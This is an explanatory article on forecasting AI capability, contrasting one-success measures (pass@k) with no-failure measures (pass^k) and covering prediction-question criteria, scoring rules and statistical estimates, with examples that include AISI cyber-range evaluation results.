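# Forecasting no-failure thresholds and single-trial success in AI capability

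## One success and unbroken success

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do usually concern whether a system will meet a threshold by a stated date. The threshold may be one success, success on every one of a set number of attempts, or a failure rate below some very low level. Two such questions can differ by a few words while their probabilities differ by a factor of three or more, and a system can meet the lenient threshold long before it meets the strict one.

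The gap exists because most current AI systems do not behave the same way every time. A language model picks each piece of its text partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can change how the rest is done. A system that changes a flight booking correctly at noon may get the same change wrong an hour later, so one success is weak evidence that the next ten attempts will succeed.

### The two measures

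Much of this testing concerns agents, which are language models that can call tools and act over many turns. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one test with fixed inputs and a fixed success criterion, and a trial as one attempt at a task. The single-trial success rate, p, is the share of trials that succeed. It can describe one task, but published figures usually average it over many tasks, often under the name pass@1.

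Over k trials of the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them succeed, averaged across tasks. Both equal p when k = 1.

Take a task with p = 0.9 and give the system ten tries. Suppose the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds on the others. All ten then fail with probability $0.1^{10}$, one in ten billion, and at least one success is as good as certain. All ten succeed with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. A system that can almost certainly do the task at some point in ten tries has about a 35% chance of getting through the ten without a failure. (Real trials often share causes of failure, which can move that second number a good deal.)

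*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three such tasks, all Python problems, with the rate at which Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved each in a single sample. The other columns below follow from those rates if samples are independent.

| Problem | p | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 35% |
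| Sum the odd numbers that sit in even positions | 0.17 | 84% | over 99.99% | about 2 in 100 million |
| Undo a given scrambling of a string | 0.005 | 5% | 39% | effectively zero |

Codex usually fails the median problem on a single try but usually solves it at least once in ten tries. It has almost no chance of solving it on all ten.

Because pass^k is averaged across tasks, it depends on how an agent's failures are distributed among them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that two agents can have the same mean success rate even if one fails on particular tasks and the other fails at random. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^10 of 90%. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has the same average success rate, but its pass^10 is 35%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in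 *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, accordingly compute pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the overall average to the kth power generally gives a different number.

Nobody knows p exactly, of course. Evaluators run each task n times, count c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k trials, drawn from those n, contains at least one success or nothing but successes:

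$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass^k is estimated for each task and then averaged over tasks. A shortcut is to raise the observed success rate, c successes in n trials, to the kth power. An online explainer, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), does this for a hypothetical flight-rebooking agent that succeeds 70% of the time, and gets a 34% chance of three successes in a row, compared with a 97% chance of at least one in three. The group-counting formula, which takes the fraction of k-trial groups with no failures, gives nearly the same answer if the 70% comes from 100 trials, but 29% if it comes from seven successes in ten. Milletarì and Kundu show that the shortcut gives too high an estimate on average, because overestimating the true success rate p raises its kth power more than an equal underestimate lowers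 it.

Both formulas also assume that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. If an agent cancels the wrong order on its first trial, it faces a different task on its second unless someone resets the database first.

### Where the measures came from

The more lenient measure, which requires only one success, is the older one. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translated pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program) into C++. They scored it by its "success rate at B", the share of problems for which it produced an acceptable program within B tries. Chen and colleagues credit that work with the metric, which they call pass@k. They drew 200 samples per problem and supplied the formula above, because drawing only k samples and checking for a success gives a noisy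 estimate. On their 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

For code, one success in a hundred samples can be useful because unit tests, small automatic checks of what a program does, can pick out the working version. Without the tests, much of the benefit is lost. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests chose among its hundred samples, but 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. So pass@k describes what a system can achieve when an accurate check is available and easy to run.

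A customer who wants a refund gets one attempt and has no such judge. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. They proposed pass^k because this kind of work requires consistency. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best agent in that test, succeeded on about 61% of single trials in the shop but had a pass^8 below 25%. Those scores are now out of date, but the measure is still used. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports both measures for current models, one for occasional success and the other for consistent success.

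Some engineers would drop the lenient measure, pass@k, almost entirely. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of a twenty-sided die that has to land on one particular face. It does so on 5% of rolls, yet its pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human waiting on the result. In forecasting, pass@k is somewhat more useful than this suggests. It fits the question of whether an AI system will find a proof of some open conjecture, since a proof checker can discard the failures, but not the question of whether the system can run a refund desk, where failures reach customers.

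### Four ways to be strict

A reliability bar is a threshold that requires either a high success rate, such as 80% or 99%, or success on every one of a set number of trials, k. The second kind, called a no-failure threshold, is the strictest. In ordinary speech, "it does this reliably" can mean any of four different requirements, which translate into probabilities in different ways.

One requirement is that the system complete the same task repeatedly, which pass^k measures. In Yao and colleagues' test, the request and the database stay the same in every trial, but the simulated customer's wording changes.

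A threshold can instead require a system to pass every one of many different tasks. Software teams keep regression suites, collections of tasks that an agent already handles, to catch anything a change has broken. Anthropic advises that the pass rate on these suites should be nearly 100%. Each task has its own p, and the chance of passing them all can't exceed the p of the hardest task. If fifty independent tasks each have a p of 99%, the chance of passing them all is 61%. If forty-nine have a p of 99.9% and one has a p of 50%, the average is almost the same, but the chance of passing them all falls to 48%.

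Success can also become less likely as a single task gets longer. The programs that Kulal and colleagues tried to translate averaged 14.7 lines. Their model was accurate on individual lines, yet taking its top choice for every line produced a working program only about a quarter of the time. If every line were equally hard and errors were independent, an accuracy of 91% per line would produce that rate. Multiplying per-step success rates can mislead, though, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and an agent may also notice the mistake and repair it.

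Even a short task can have several requirements. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) grade agents on business workflows such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt passes only if it changes the right records and no others and, in some tasks, if the reply to the customer also meets set conditions. They call this conjunctive grading. More generally, a conjunctive event is one that occurs only if all of its component events occur, such as completing ten refunds without an error or passing every test in a regression suite.

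A required success rate, unlike a no-failure threshold, allows some failures. A system with a true success rate of 99% meets a 99% requirement but has only a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. A short perfect record doesn't establish a high rate either, since a system with a 90% success rate will succeed in all of ten trials about a third of the time. Safety engineers set far stricter rates than any used in AI testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard, SIL 4, that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

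### Forecasts, prices and scores

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. Prediction markets produce these numbers through trading. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 35 cents implies a probability of roughly 35%, because anyone who thought the event much more likely would expect to profit by buying, which would push the price up. Fees, thin trading and the cost of locking up money until the outcome is known make the price less accurate, but it is still a usable estimate of the probability.

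Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen. If only 50 do, the forecaster is overconfident at that level.

No single event can show whether someone is well calibrated, and calibration alone is a low standard. A person who knows that half the questions in a set resolve "yes" can answer 50% to every one and be perfectly calibrated, even though those forecasts don't distinguish the questions that will resolve "yes" from those that won't.

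The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

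The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. It can also measure the effect of confusing the two thresholds. For the earlier task with p = 0.9, a forecaster who gives a 35% chance of ten successes in ten trials can expect a score of about 0.23. One who answers 90%, the single-trial rate, can expect 0.53, which is much worse than the expected score for answering 50%. The same person might be well calibrated on questions that ask for one success, so a track record that pools both kinds of question could hide the problem.

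The central question is whether forecasters discount correctly when moving from "can do it" to "does it every time". In the running example, a contract on the next trial is worth 90 cents and a contract on ten clean trials is worth 35, so the discount should be 55 cents. A crowd that pays 60 cents for the ten-trial contract has discounted too little, and a crowd that pays 10 has discounted too much. Forecasters could make either error. People who have just watched a system succeed may barely lower the price. People who know the formula may apply it to an average success rate that mixes very easy tasks with impossible ones, and end up with a price that is too low. The fair price also depends on p, which is itself a guess. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the fair price of the ten-trial contract from 35 cents to 60.

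## Reading what a question requires

To forecast a strict question, a forecaster needs p, the number of trials and a rule for what counts as failure. The last two have to come from the question's criteria, and many questions leave out one or both. Take "Will an AI system reliably process refunds by the end of 2027?" and suppose the best system has a p of 0.95 on every refund. If "reliably" means at least 45 successes in 50 trials, that system has a 96% chance of passing. If it means 50 out of 50, the chance is 8%, and knowing more about AI wouldn't help a forecaster decide which meaning applies.

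According to the *FAQ* of Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores probability forecasts, readers of a good question should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies its terms. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no. They contain most of the details that affect the probability, and the title often omits these details.

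### A checklist for resolution criteria

| What to look for | Effect on the chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Number of trials, and how many may fail | Every extra required success lowers it |
| One task repeated, or many different tasks | With many tasks, the hardest one sets a ceiling |
| Retries | Free retries can turn a strict bar into a lenient one |
| Who picks the trials | It rises if developers choose which runs to publish |
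| What counts as failure | It rises if graders excuse interrupted or disputed runs |
| Which version, with what budget | Looser limits raise it |
| Whether anyone will run the test | It falls if nobody has a reason to |
| How many systems may try | Every extra entrant raises it |
| Who decides, and on what evidence | It rises if a developer's word is enough |

Some question writers address retries in the title. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) concerns coding problems and specifies "on its first try". A system gets one attempt per problem, so the threshold is an average single-trial success rate above 80%. Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) adds "on its first run", so a single trial decides the result. But unless the criteria forbid it, a developer could run the system fifty times in private and then announce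 the next run as the first.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, argued about which trials should count for the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which covered the 2023, 2024 and 2025 contests. One trader proposed testing a new model on the 2024 exam. Another thought only a result on the 2025 exam could count, and a third disagreed. The difference matters because anyone can run a model on an old exam at any time, as often as they like, and publish only the best result.

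A small change in the definition of failure can have a large effect on the chance of a clean record. Suppose an agent handles 95% of refunds correctly and, in another 3%, pays the right sum but gives the customer a wrong explanation. If a lenient grader passes those cases, p is 0.98 instead of the 0.95 a strict grader would record, and the chance of ten refunds without a failure is 82% instead of 60%.

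A system that would pass a test may never take it, because developers lose interest in old benchmarks. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022), which concerns a collection of coding problems, was scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2025. It was still unresolved in June 2026, though not necessarily for this reason. If a forecaster thinks a system has an 80% chance of passing if tested but only a 50% chance of being tested in time, and the question resolves "no" for an untested system, the forecast should be 40%.

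### How many systems may try

Suppose a question resolves "yes" if any AI system completes ten trials without a failure, and each entrant has a 5% chance of doing so. With one entrant the fair price is 5 cents. With thirty independent entrants, the chance that all of them fall short is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%, so

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{30} \approx 0.79$$

A system with a 5% chance of ten clean trials has a p of about 0.74, which means it fails about a quarter of the time. Even if every system in the field were this unreliable, this question would have a 79% chance of resolving "yes". A system that passed would have only a 5% chance of passing again.

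Real entrants aren't independent. Developers use similar methods and training data, so if one system fails at a step, they may all fail at it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the task contains some obstacle that no current system can handle, and that otherwise each entrant has a 10% chance of a clean run. Each one still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the thirty succeeds drops to 48%. If the entrants always succeeded or failed together, it would be 5%. So the forecaster has to estimate how much the entrants have in common, and that estimate can change the forecast almost as much as p does.

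Entrants are also harder to count than companies, because a new version of a model, the same model with different supporting software, and a second batch of trials each count as another entry. If each of the thirty independent entrants gets three batches, the chance of at least one clean batch is 99%. A question writer can remove most of this effect by naming a single system and a single batch, or by requiring a repeat. If every entrant that passes has to pass a second time, the 79% chance falls to about 7%.

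### Two Metaculus questions on general AI

Two widely quoted Metaculus questions are about when "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" will arrive. Each requires one system to meet four conditions. The weaker question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the Metaculus page under that title gives the conditions in their earlier form. For the stronger question, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has wording from March 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the question, has a complete but slightly older text.

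| Question | Condition | Kind of bar |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test (judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | "Reliably", with no number of trials |
| | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what pronouns refer to | Average over many items |
| | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Exam score, no repeat required |
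| | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | One success at learning, no repeat required |
| First general AI system | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | "Reliably", but one demonstration is enough |
| | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent | One demonstration |
| | Reach 90% mean accuracy on a set of exam questions across many subjects | Average over subjects |
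| | Solve 90% of interview-level APPS coding problems with one answer each | Average single-trial rate, no retries |

"Reliably" appears once in each question's list of conditions, both times in the Turing test condition. It adds almost nothing to the stronger question, because the same paragraph accepts a single well-designed demonstration. The earlier text of the weaker question has no such sentence and doesn't specify a number of trials, so the "weakly general" question may be the stricter of the two on this point. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the weaker question's four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. If that is right, a large part of the forecast depends on the meaning of "reliably", which nobody has defined.

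Neither question contains a no-failure threshold over repeated trials. The closest requirement is in the older text of the stronger question, which called for at least 75% accuracy in every subject as well as a 90% mean. The March 2026 wording requires only the mean. A system that averages 92% but scores 70% in one subject would meet the newer condition and fail the older one. Manifold still displays the older clause but states that its market resolves by the same criteria as Metaculus, so a trader who reads only the Manifold text could be betting on a slightly stricter condition.

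A single system must meet all four conditions. If each condition has a 70% chance of being met by some date, the chance that all four are met is 24% when they are independent and 70% when the same advances bring all of them at once. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth for the language tests, but I expect it to be a poor one for assembling the model car, which also depends on progress in robotics.

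The rules on evidence relax the requirements further. The stronger question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. Developers who make such a statement need not report how many attempts failed. They could also vouch for an APPS score that no outsider had measured, which would get around the problem of abandoned benchmarks.

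In mid-March 2026 the community estimate for the first general AI system was September 2032. Forecasters had listed "reliable >50-step agent chains" among the relevant factors, but none of the question's conditions requires a system to complete such chains repeatedly. The date is an estimate of when one system will have reached two required averages and given two demonstrations, or when its developers will have credibly said that it can. It is therefore a poor guide to when an AI system could do varied work without errors.

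### One simulated network, two readings

The answer to a question about AI capability can depend on whether the question requires one success or consistent success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. After that result, the answer to "Has an AI system completed the attack?" was yes, but the answer to "Does it complete the attack every time?" was still no.

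At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

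| System | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
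| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

If we take the two Mythos Preview rates at face value and assume independent attempts, going from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 raises the chance of at least one completion in ten further tries from 97% to 99.99%. The chance of completing all ten rises about a thousandfold, from 6 in a million to 6 in a thousand, but is still below 1%. So the improvement doesn't change whether either outcome is likely.

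Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If both versions had a true rate of 45%, their scores would differ by three or more completions in roughly a quarter of comparisons. The improvement is probably real, since only the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, but its size is uncertain. A question that required at least three completions in ten would have gone from no to yes between the two GPT-5.5 reports.

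Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 to confusion between versions. Some evaluators had tested an earlier version, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5. A question that names only "Mythos Preview" could therefore be answered either way, depending on the version tested.

A limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, can by itself decide the answer to a no-failure question. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task on a separate set of shorter security tasks. Six of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them under the limit, and on every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six with the limit in place.

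AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. In December 2026, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models met the strict threshold (success in every run) at the same time as the lenient one (success in at least one run), so a long gap between the two isn't inevitable.

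Whether these results would settle a no-failure question depends on its exact wording. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs. That model would therefore fail if the question required all twelve runs to succeed, but pass if it counted only failures within the model's control. A setup error also gave both models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so a careful judge might rule that they hadn't taken the test the question specified. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a question about the publicly available versions would need different evidence.

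Twelve straight successes don't establish a very high success rate either, since a model with a true rate of 90% would achieve them 28% of the time. All twelve runs were also on one network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization". Results from Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, support his caution. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, and solved none in the top difficulty class.

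### Matching the bar to the purpose

For harmful use, one success may be enough. At a 30% success rate per attempt, an attacker with five independent tries has an 83% chance of getting in at least once. The defender faces a no-failure threshold, with a 17% chance of stopping all five. This is why evaluators of dangerous capabilities often report lenient measures. Irregular, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, and gives an average success rate for longer scenarios.

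Using the lenient bar means assuming that failed attempts do the attacker little harm. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and AISI imposed no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack, in which case the attacker's chance of success is 30% rather than 83%. An attacker with thousands of poorly monitored targets is much closer to the 83% case than one who needs to get into a particular bank.

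Handing over work unsupervised calls for a high success rate, and the right level depends on what a failure costs. If a success saves an amount G and a failure loses an amount L, delegation pays on average when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose a correctly handled claim saves an insurer $20 and a wrong one costs $480. The agent then needs a p above 96% to break even. If a reviewer catches most errors before they reach a customer, L falls and so does the required p, though the reviewer's wages reduce G, which offsets some of the drop.

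A no-failure threshold fits work in which a single error, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records, is irreversible or would end the whole arrangement. The acceptable failure rate falls quickly as the number of operations grows. A 95% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an error requires a failure rate of about one in 20,000.

Setting the reliability threshold too high or too low causes problems. A government that waited for a perfect record before treating a model as a cyber risk would not have acted in May 2026, when the best model was completing The Last Ones in 6 out of 10 attempts. An insurer that accepted the same success rate for handling claims would get four in ten wrong.

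## From a single-trial rate to the chance of no failure

Once the criteria have settled how many trials a question requires and what counts as failure, a forecaster has to turn a success rate into the chance of a clean record. If the trials are independent and share the same single-trial rate, p, each one multiplies the chance of a clean record by p:

$$P(\text{no failure in } k \text{ trials}) = p^k$$

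| p | 10 clean trials | 100 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

When failures are rare, the chance of no failures in $k$ trials is close to $e^{-k(1-p)}$, where $k(1-p)$ is the expected number of failures. That chance is about 37% if the expected number is one and about 90% if it is a tenth. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore allows ten times as many trials with the same chance of no failures.

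Solving the formula for p shows that a system needs $p = q^{1/k}$ to have a chance q of completing k trials without a failure. For 100 trials, a 90% chance requires a p of about 0.99895, or one failure in roughly 950 trials, and a 50% chance requires about 0.993. A developer whose system succeeds 99% of the time would have to remove about nine-tenths of its failures to reach that 90% chance.

Small errors in p matter more as k grows. Suppose tests estimate p at 0.99, plus or minus half a percentage point. The chance of 100 trials without a failure could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Measuring p that precisely takes about 1,500 trials, but AISI's network tests had ten or twelve attempts per model.

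The formula does not apply when trials share a cause of failure. An agent that makes no mistakes but relies on a booking system that is down one day in ten has an average success rate of 90%. If outages occur at random, the agent has a 35% chance of completing ten bookings made on ten separate days, but a 90% chance if it makes all ten on the same day.

### When success rates differ

An average success rate hides differences between tasks, which can raise or lower the chance of no failures depending on whether the trials repeat one task or cover different ones.

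If one task has a success rate of 0.99 and another has a rate of 0.5, the average is 0.745, and squaring it gives a naive estimate of 0.555 for the chance of two successes. If someone picks one of the tasks by tossing a coin and runs it twice, the chance of two successes is either 0.98 or 0.25, which averages to 0.615. If they instead run each task once, the chance that both succeed is 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495. The naive estimate is about 0.06 too low for the repeated task and about 0.06 too high for the two different tasks. With two tasks, both errors equal the variance of the two rates.

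The repeated-task result is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The curve $p^k$ bends upwards, so the average of its values at several points is at least as high as its value at the average point. For different tasks the inequality reverses, because the product of several success rates with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal.

With 20 trials the gap is much wider. The naive figure is 0.3%. Repeating the task chosen by the coin toss gives 41%, nearly all of it from the chance that the coin picked the 0.99 task. Running ten tasks of each type once gives 0.09%.

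| What happens in each trial | Formula | 2 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task, picked at random once | Average of $p^k$ | 0.615 | 41% |
| A new task, picked at random each time | Average of p, to the power k | 0.555 | 0.3% |
| Every task in a fixed set, equally often | Product of the rates | 0.495 | 0.09% |

The middle row applies to a refund desk that receives requests at random from a large, stable pool. Earlier successes give no information about how hard the next request will be, so the naive formula is correct as long as the forecaster knows the average success rate.

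Forecasters usually don't know the true success rate, and this uncertainty has the same effect as picking a task by coin toss. A forecaster who thinks a system's rate on a task is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.5 should predict a 41% chance of 20 trials without a failure, then revise that forecast as results arrive. One success raises the chance that the next trial will succeed from 0.745 to 0.826, and after five straight successes there is a 97% chance that the true rate is 0.99.

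Evaluators must decide whether to spend their budget on more runs of each task or on more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in an average success rate into differences between tasks and chance variation between runs. Extra runs reduce only the variation between runs. If a benchmark has 50 tasks whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated average for the wider population of tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, even with unlimited runs. That figure also assumes that the 50 tasks are a random sample, and extra runs can't correct for difficult cases that the benchmark leaves out.

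### The beta-binomial model

Two possible success rates are enough to show the effect, but a real collection of tasks has many. A common way to describe them is a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α+β), and the rates cluster more tightly around that average as α+β grows. The beta-binomial model supposes that each task's success rate comes from this curve and that repeated runs of the task are then independent. It gives the chance that all k runs of a randomly chosen task succeed as

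$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\times\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{\alpha+k-1}{\alpha+\beta+k-1}$$

Each factor is the chance that the next run succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors rise towards 1 because each success makes it more likely that the task is easy.

The four collections of tasks below all have an average success rate of 90%.

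| Spread of rates across tasks | α, β | pass^10 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | 0.003% |
| Standard deviation of 3 points | 90, 10 | 37% | 0.07% |
| Standard deviation of 9 points | 9, 1 | 47% | 8% |
| Standard deviation of 21 points | 0.9, 0.1 | 74% | 59% |

A forecaster who knew only the average success rate could be wrong about pass^100 by a factor of more than ten thousand. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, show why this error grows with the number of trials. If every task has the same success rate, each extra trial cuts the chance of no failure by the same fraction. If the rates instead follow a beta distribution across tasks, pass^k eventually falls only in proportion to $k^{-\beta}$. With β = 1, doubling an already large number of trials roughly halves the chance of no failure. β depends on how many tasks have success rates very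 close to 1, which is hard to estimate from a handful of runs per task.

The model can describe either a collection of tasks or a forecaster's uncertainty about a single task. In the second case, α and β work roughly like counts of past successes and failures, and each new result adds one to the matching count.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has completed n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a record is $(1-f)^n$. The largest f that would still produce the record 5% of the time is

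$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is known as the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, when n is above 30, to doctors who read that an operation has had no complications. If 60 patients have had no complications, the true complication rate could still be about 5%.

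When there are fewer trials, the exact formula is better. By that formula, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs without a failure on AISI's Zero Energy network are consistent with a success rate as low as 78%.

To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure, because $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05. Some statisticians use a stricter standard. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, calculates the failure rate that would produce no failures 2.5% of the time, which matches the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

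| Success rate to establish | Clean trials at the 5% level | Clean trials at the 2.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 36 |
| 99% | 299 | 368 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

To support a claim of 99% single-trial success at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one fails.

Passing such a test at 95% confidence means that a system with p below 0.99 would have passed less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that p exceeds 0.99.

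*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds makes the result far too pessimistic. If an evaluator has 30 clean runs on each of ten different tasks, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 10% on each task's failure rate. Multiplying the ten success rates of 90% gives a 35% chance of getting through all ten tasks. But it is very unlikely that all ten tasks have their highest plausible failure rates. The evaluator can instead treat each pass through the ten tasks as a single trial. All 30 passes were clean, so the lower bound on the chance of another clean pass is about 90%.

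### Forecasting the next trials

A confidence bound is a worst case, and a forecaster needs a probability. Getting one requires a prior, which is a distribution describing what the forecaster believed about p before seeing any results. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

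$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is the rule of succession. After 20 clean runs it gives 21/22, or about 95%.

For 20 more clean runs, raising 21/22 to the 20th power gives 39%, but that answer repeats the earlier mistake of raising an average to a power. The uniform prior is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so 20 successes turn it into one with α = 21 and β = 1. The beta-binomial formula becomes

$$\frac{21}{22}\times\frac{22}{23}\times\cdots\times\frac{40}{41} = \frac{21}{41}\approx 51\%$$

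Under this prior, a clean record of any length has a slightly better than even chance of doubling. After 20 clean runs, the chance of 100 more is 21/121, or 17%. A forecaster would need to see 899 clean runs before giving 100 more a 90% chance.

These answers depend heavily on the prior. A uniform prior gives p an even chance of being below 0.5, which is a strange belief about a product already on sale. The Jeffreys prior, with α = β = 0.5, puts more weight near 0 and 1. After the same 20 clean runs, it gives a 71% chance of 20 more. The choice between these two conventional priors, neither of which uses any knowledge of AI, therefore changes the price of the contract by 20 cents. A better prior would come from the results of similar systems on similar tasks, for example by fitting a beta distribution to them.

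The methods differ even more when the data contain one failure. Suppose a system succeeds in 19 trials out of 20, and we want the chance that it would complete 20 trials without a failure. The plug-in estimate, which raises the observed success rate to the 20th power, gives $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The group-counting formula gives 0%, because the only group of 20 trials in the data contains the failure. The beta-binomial formula with a uniform prior gives 26%.

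The group-counting estimate is unbiased, even though an estimate of 0 looks absurd for one task. If the true p is 0.95, the estimate will be 1 in 36% of experiments and 0 in the rest, so its average equals the true value of 0.36. The plug-in estimate would average about 0.52 over the same experiments.

For a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the group-counting formula works better because the zeros and ones average out. It is unsuitable for forecasting a single task, because it gives either 0% or 100%, and 20 trials are too few to justify either. The beta-binomial estimate of 26% is the better forecast in that case, provided the prior is reasonable.

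### Predicting long runs from short ones

The group-counting formula needs at least k runs of every task. If a question is about 1,000 trials and the evaluator can run each task only 20 times, the evaluator needs a statistical model to extrapolate from the 20 runs.

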